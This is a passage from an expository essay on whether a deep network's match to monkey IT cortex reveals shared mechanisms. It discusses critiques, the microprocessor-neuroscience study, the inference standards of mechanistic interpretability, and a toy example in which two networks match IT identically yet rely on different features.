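Bowers and colleagues want researchers to change one property at a time and to choose tests that a model would probably fail if it were wrong. They say current networks account for almost no findings from psychology. Biscione and colleagues describe a test in which an experimenter flips the top part of an object's silhouette from left to right, which changes the overall shape but leaves most local details intact. People become much worse at recognising the object, whereas networks typically do about as well as before. This suggests that the networks rely on local details, and the test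 required no brain recordings.

Cao and Yamins had already answered part of this criticism with a "no-miracles" argument, which philosophers use to defend the truth of successful scientific theories. They argue that a network that predicts the responses of IT neurons without having learned from neural data must share something important with the brain, because there are far more ways to get those responses wrong than right. They point out that untrained networks, shallower networks, the wrong layers of trained networks and perfect category labels all predict the responses less well.

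These comparisons show that predicting IT is not trivial, but they do not show that the property a network shares with IT is a mechanism. Two clocks with different mechanisms can agree because both keep time. Similarly, a network and IT may respond alike because both track which things in the world look alike or occur together. This is presumably how the language models predicted macaque IT from captions alone.

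Other researchers replied to Bowers and colleagues directly:

- Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, agree that networks often miss known properties of human vision. They would keep deep learning but change the tasks to ones that biological vision evolved to solve, such as understanding scenes and preparing skilled actions.
- Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) value networks as a general framework that can cover many psychological phenomena at once.
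- Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, say that the mismatch with human strategies is getting worse as networks grow, but that better data and training methods can correct it.

All three replies defend networks as a way to study vision, but none argues that a high score proves a particular network works like the brain.

Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021) point out in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* that researchers running controlled experiments often do not know which human abilities a model should reproduce, so they cannot say which failures would refute it. Visual illusions are one example, but Biscione and colleagues answer that a model of human vision should show the same illusions as people even when nobody knows what causes them.

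Passing a controlled test may not reveal a shared mechanism either. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* reports that networks and people reacted the same way when experimenters changed the energy of an image. The paper suggests that the similarity may come from the image itself rather than from anything particular to the network.

### A processor that people already understand

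Model recovery tests similarity scores on a network that researchers already know. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) similarly tested the usual methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers understand completely, a simulation of the 6502 chip from early home computers. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

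They first disabled each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Among the remaining 385, some stopped only one game when disabled. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that a particular game happens to need. A neuroscientist might have called one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor", but its function isn't specific to that game.

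Jonas and Kording then measured tuning, as physiologists do when they record a neuron's response to different images. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed. The researchers knew from the chip's design that the ones they examined did not directly control brightness.

Other methods found some real structure. One tested which parts of the chip help to predict activity in other parts. It correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, influence the accumulator, where the chip collects results, but in the game Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns and recovered the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. None of this revealed that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and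 sends numbers to the circuit that carries it out, which is what an engineering student learns about the chip.

Knowing what a neuron responds to may be more useful than knowing what a transistor responds to. The three games were also complicated behaviours, and Jonas and Kording acknowledge that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. The experiment is still a warning for anyone who wants to interpret a network through IT, because much of what people know about IT neurons is their tuning. A network unit and an IT neuron could have the same tuning and both play a role that the tuning does not reveal.

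### What interpretability researchers ask for

Researchers can record every unit in a network, disable any part and repeat the experiment exactly, as Jonas and Kording did with the chip. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use this access to look for the computations that produce a network's outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out what they have to establish before they can claim to have found such a computation.

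A layer may contain information that the network never uses. Similarly, researchers can read an object's category from activity in many human visual areas, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. An experimenter can test whether a network uses some information by removing or changing it and checking whether the output changes as expected.

Disabling a part of a system can show that the part matters, but not what it does. Briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's singing at once, but if the region is permanently destroyed, the singing recovers. The sudden silencing apparently disturbs other circuits, which makes the region look more essential than it is. In language models, a disabled component can look less important than it is, because later components sometimes compensate for it.

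Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to say what operation a part performs and to predict which later quantities will and will not change when they disturb it. Researchers then must work out how the parts depend on one another. In mice preparing a movement, for instance, activity on one side of a motor area recovered after researchers briefly silenced that side, but not after they silenced both sides. This indicated that each side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Finally, researchers should check whether the explanation holds in other conditions, such as a copy of the network trained from different starting weights.

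The Transmitter's essay on neuroscience and machine learning uses a drug's side effect to show why causal claims need interventions. L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and can also cause headaches, so a headache may help predict that the drug is working. But treating the headache with a painkiller would not bring the symptoms back. A causal relation still holds after such an intervention. The essay also warns that interventions can mislead, making part of a network appear responsible for a function it does not perform.

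The same approach can test why a network predicts the brain. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes language models that had learned only from written text but predicted activity in the auditory cortex, which processes sound. When Toneva and colleagues located and disrupted the information about word length inside a model, it could no longer predict the auditory cortex. Word length had made the prediction possible because longer written words usually have more speech sounds, which the auditory cortex tracks.

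Toneva concludes that researchers should treat trained networks as model organisms, like mice or fruit flies. Nobody designed their mechanisms to express a theory of the brain, so researchers have to discover those mechanisms before the networks can explain anything. A match to the brain therefore means little until researchers have interpreted the network, whereas the hope for brain-like, interpretable networks depends on the match making interpretation easier. Toneva adds that the team noticed the problem only because the auditory cortex was already fairly well understood. A similar coincidence would be harder to spot in IT.

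### What a match with IT lets someone predict

A simple case shows what even a perfect match leaves open. Take two invented networks, P and Q, that are identical up to a late layer. In that layer, the feature *o* is 1 if the photograph contains the outline of a dog, and the feature *h* is 1 if it contains a hedge. The networks differ only in how they use the two features:

P's dog score = 0.9*o* + 0.1*h*

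Q's dog score = 0.1*o* + 0.9*h*

Each network answers "dog" if the score is above 0.5.

| Photograph | *o* | *h* | P's dog score | Q's dog score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in front of a hedge | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dog on a beach | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hedge without a dog | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Dog in front of a hedge, with *o* silenced | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If every dog in the training photographs stood in front of a hedge and no other photograph contained a hedge, P, which recognises dogs, and Q, which recognises hedges, would be equally accurate on those photographs. Their late layers respond identically to every image, so they also match IT equally well by RSA, linear predictivity, reverse predictivity or the matching of single units. No comparison between IT and this layer's activity can distinguish P from Q, because the difference lies in the weights after the layer.

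Real matches are also incomplete, and a score does not show which properties are missing. Kamitani (2026), in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, built an artificial "brain" that represented five properties of an object: its horizontal position, vertical position, size, orientation and colour. One toy network kept only the two positions, another kept only the other three properties, and a third kept all five. All three scored 0.99 on a standard measure, the highest correlation possible between a weighted sum of the brain's activity and a weighted sum of the network's.

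RSA gave the two partial networks different scores, 0.57 and 0.72, but could not identify what each had lost. Kamitani then tested one property at a time by checking whether changing it had corresponding effects in the brain and the network. The error was about 0.02 for properties a network had kept and 0.57 for those it had lost, about as high as for a network with no useful information. The test can find differences only in properties the researcher has thought to include.

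For a network whose late layer matches IT well but imperfectly, the match helps with some questions and not others:

| Question about the network | Does the match help to answer it? |
|---|---|
| Can a weighted sum of the layer's units tell dogs from cars? | Yes, if IT can and the layer predicts the relevant part of IT's activity |
| Does the layer respond more similarly to a dog and a horse than to a dog and a car? | Yes, if the RSA score is high for similar images |
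| What does a particular unit respond to? | Only if the unit itself matches a neuron that people can describe |
| Will the network recognise a line drawing of a dog? | No, unless the comparison included line drawings, and even then the later weights matter |
| Does the dog score depend on the dog or on the hedge? | No |
| What will happen to the dog score if someone silences a unit? | No |
| How do earlier layers compute this layer's activity? | No |

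An engineer could answer the first two questions more reliably by running the network on photographs of dogs, horses and cars.

The match can still suggest what to look for. Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found in a network as a hypothesis about the outside world that needs independent evidence, because the two may compute differently. The same caution applies when using the brain to interpret a network. If physiologists found that IT neurons rely on outlines to identify animals, an investigator could predict that silencing *o* would lower a network's dog score to almost nothing. The prediction would be right for P and wrong for Q, so the investigator would have to silence *o* to find out which network it was.
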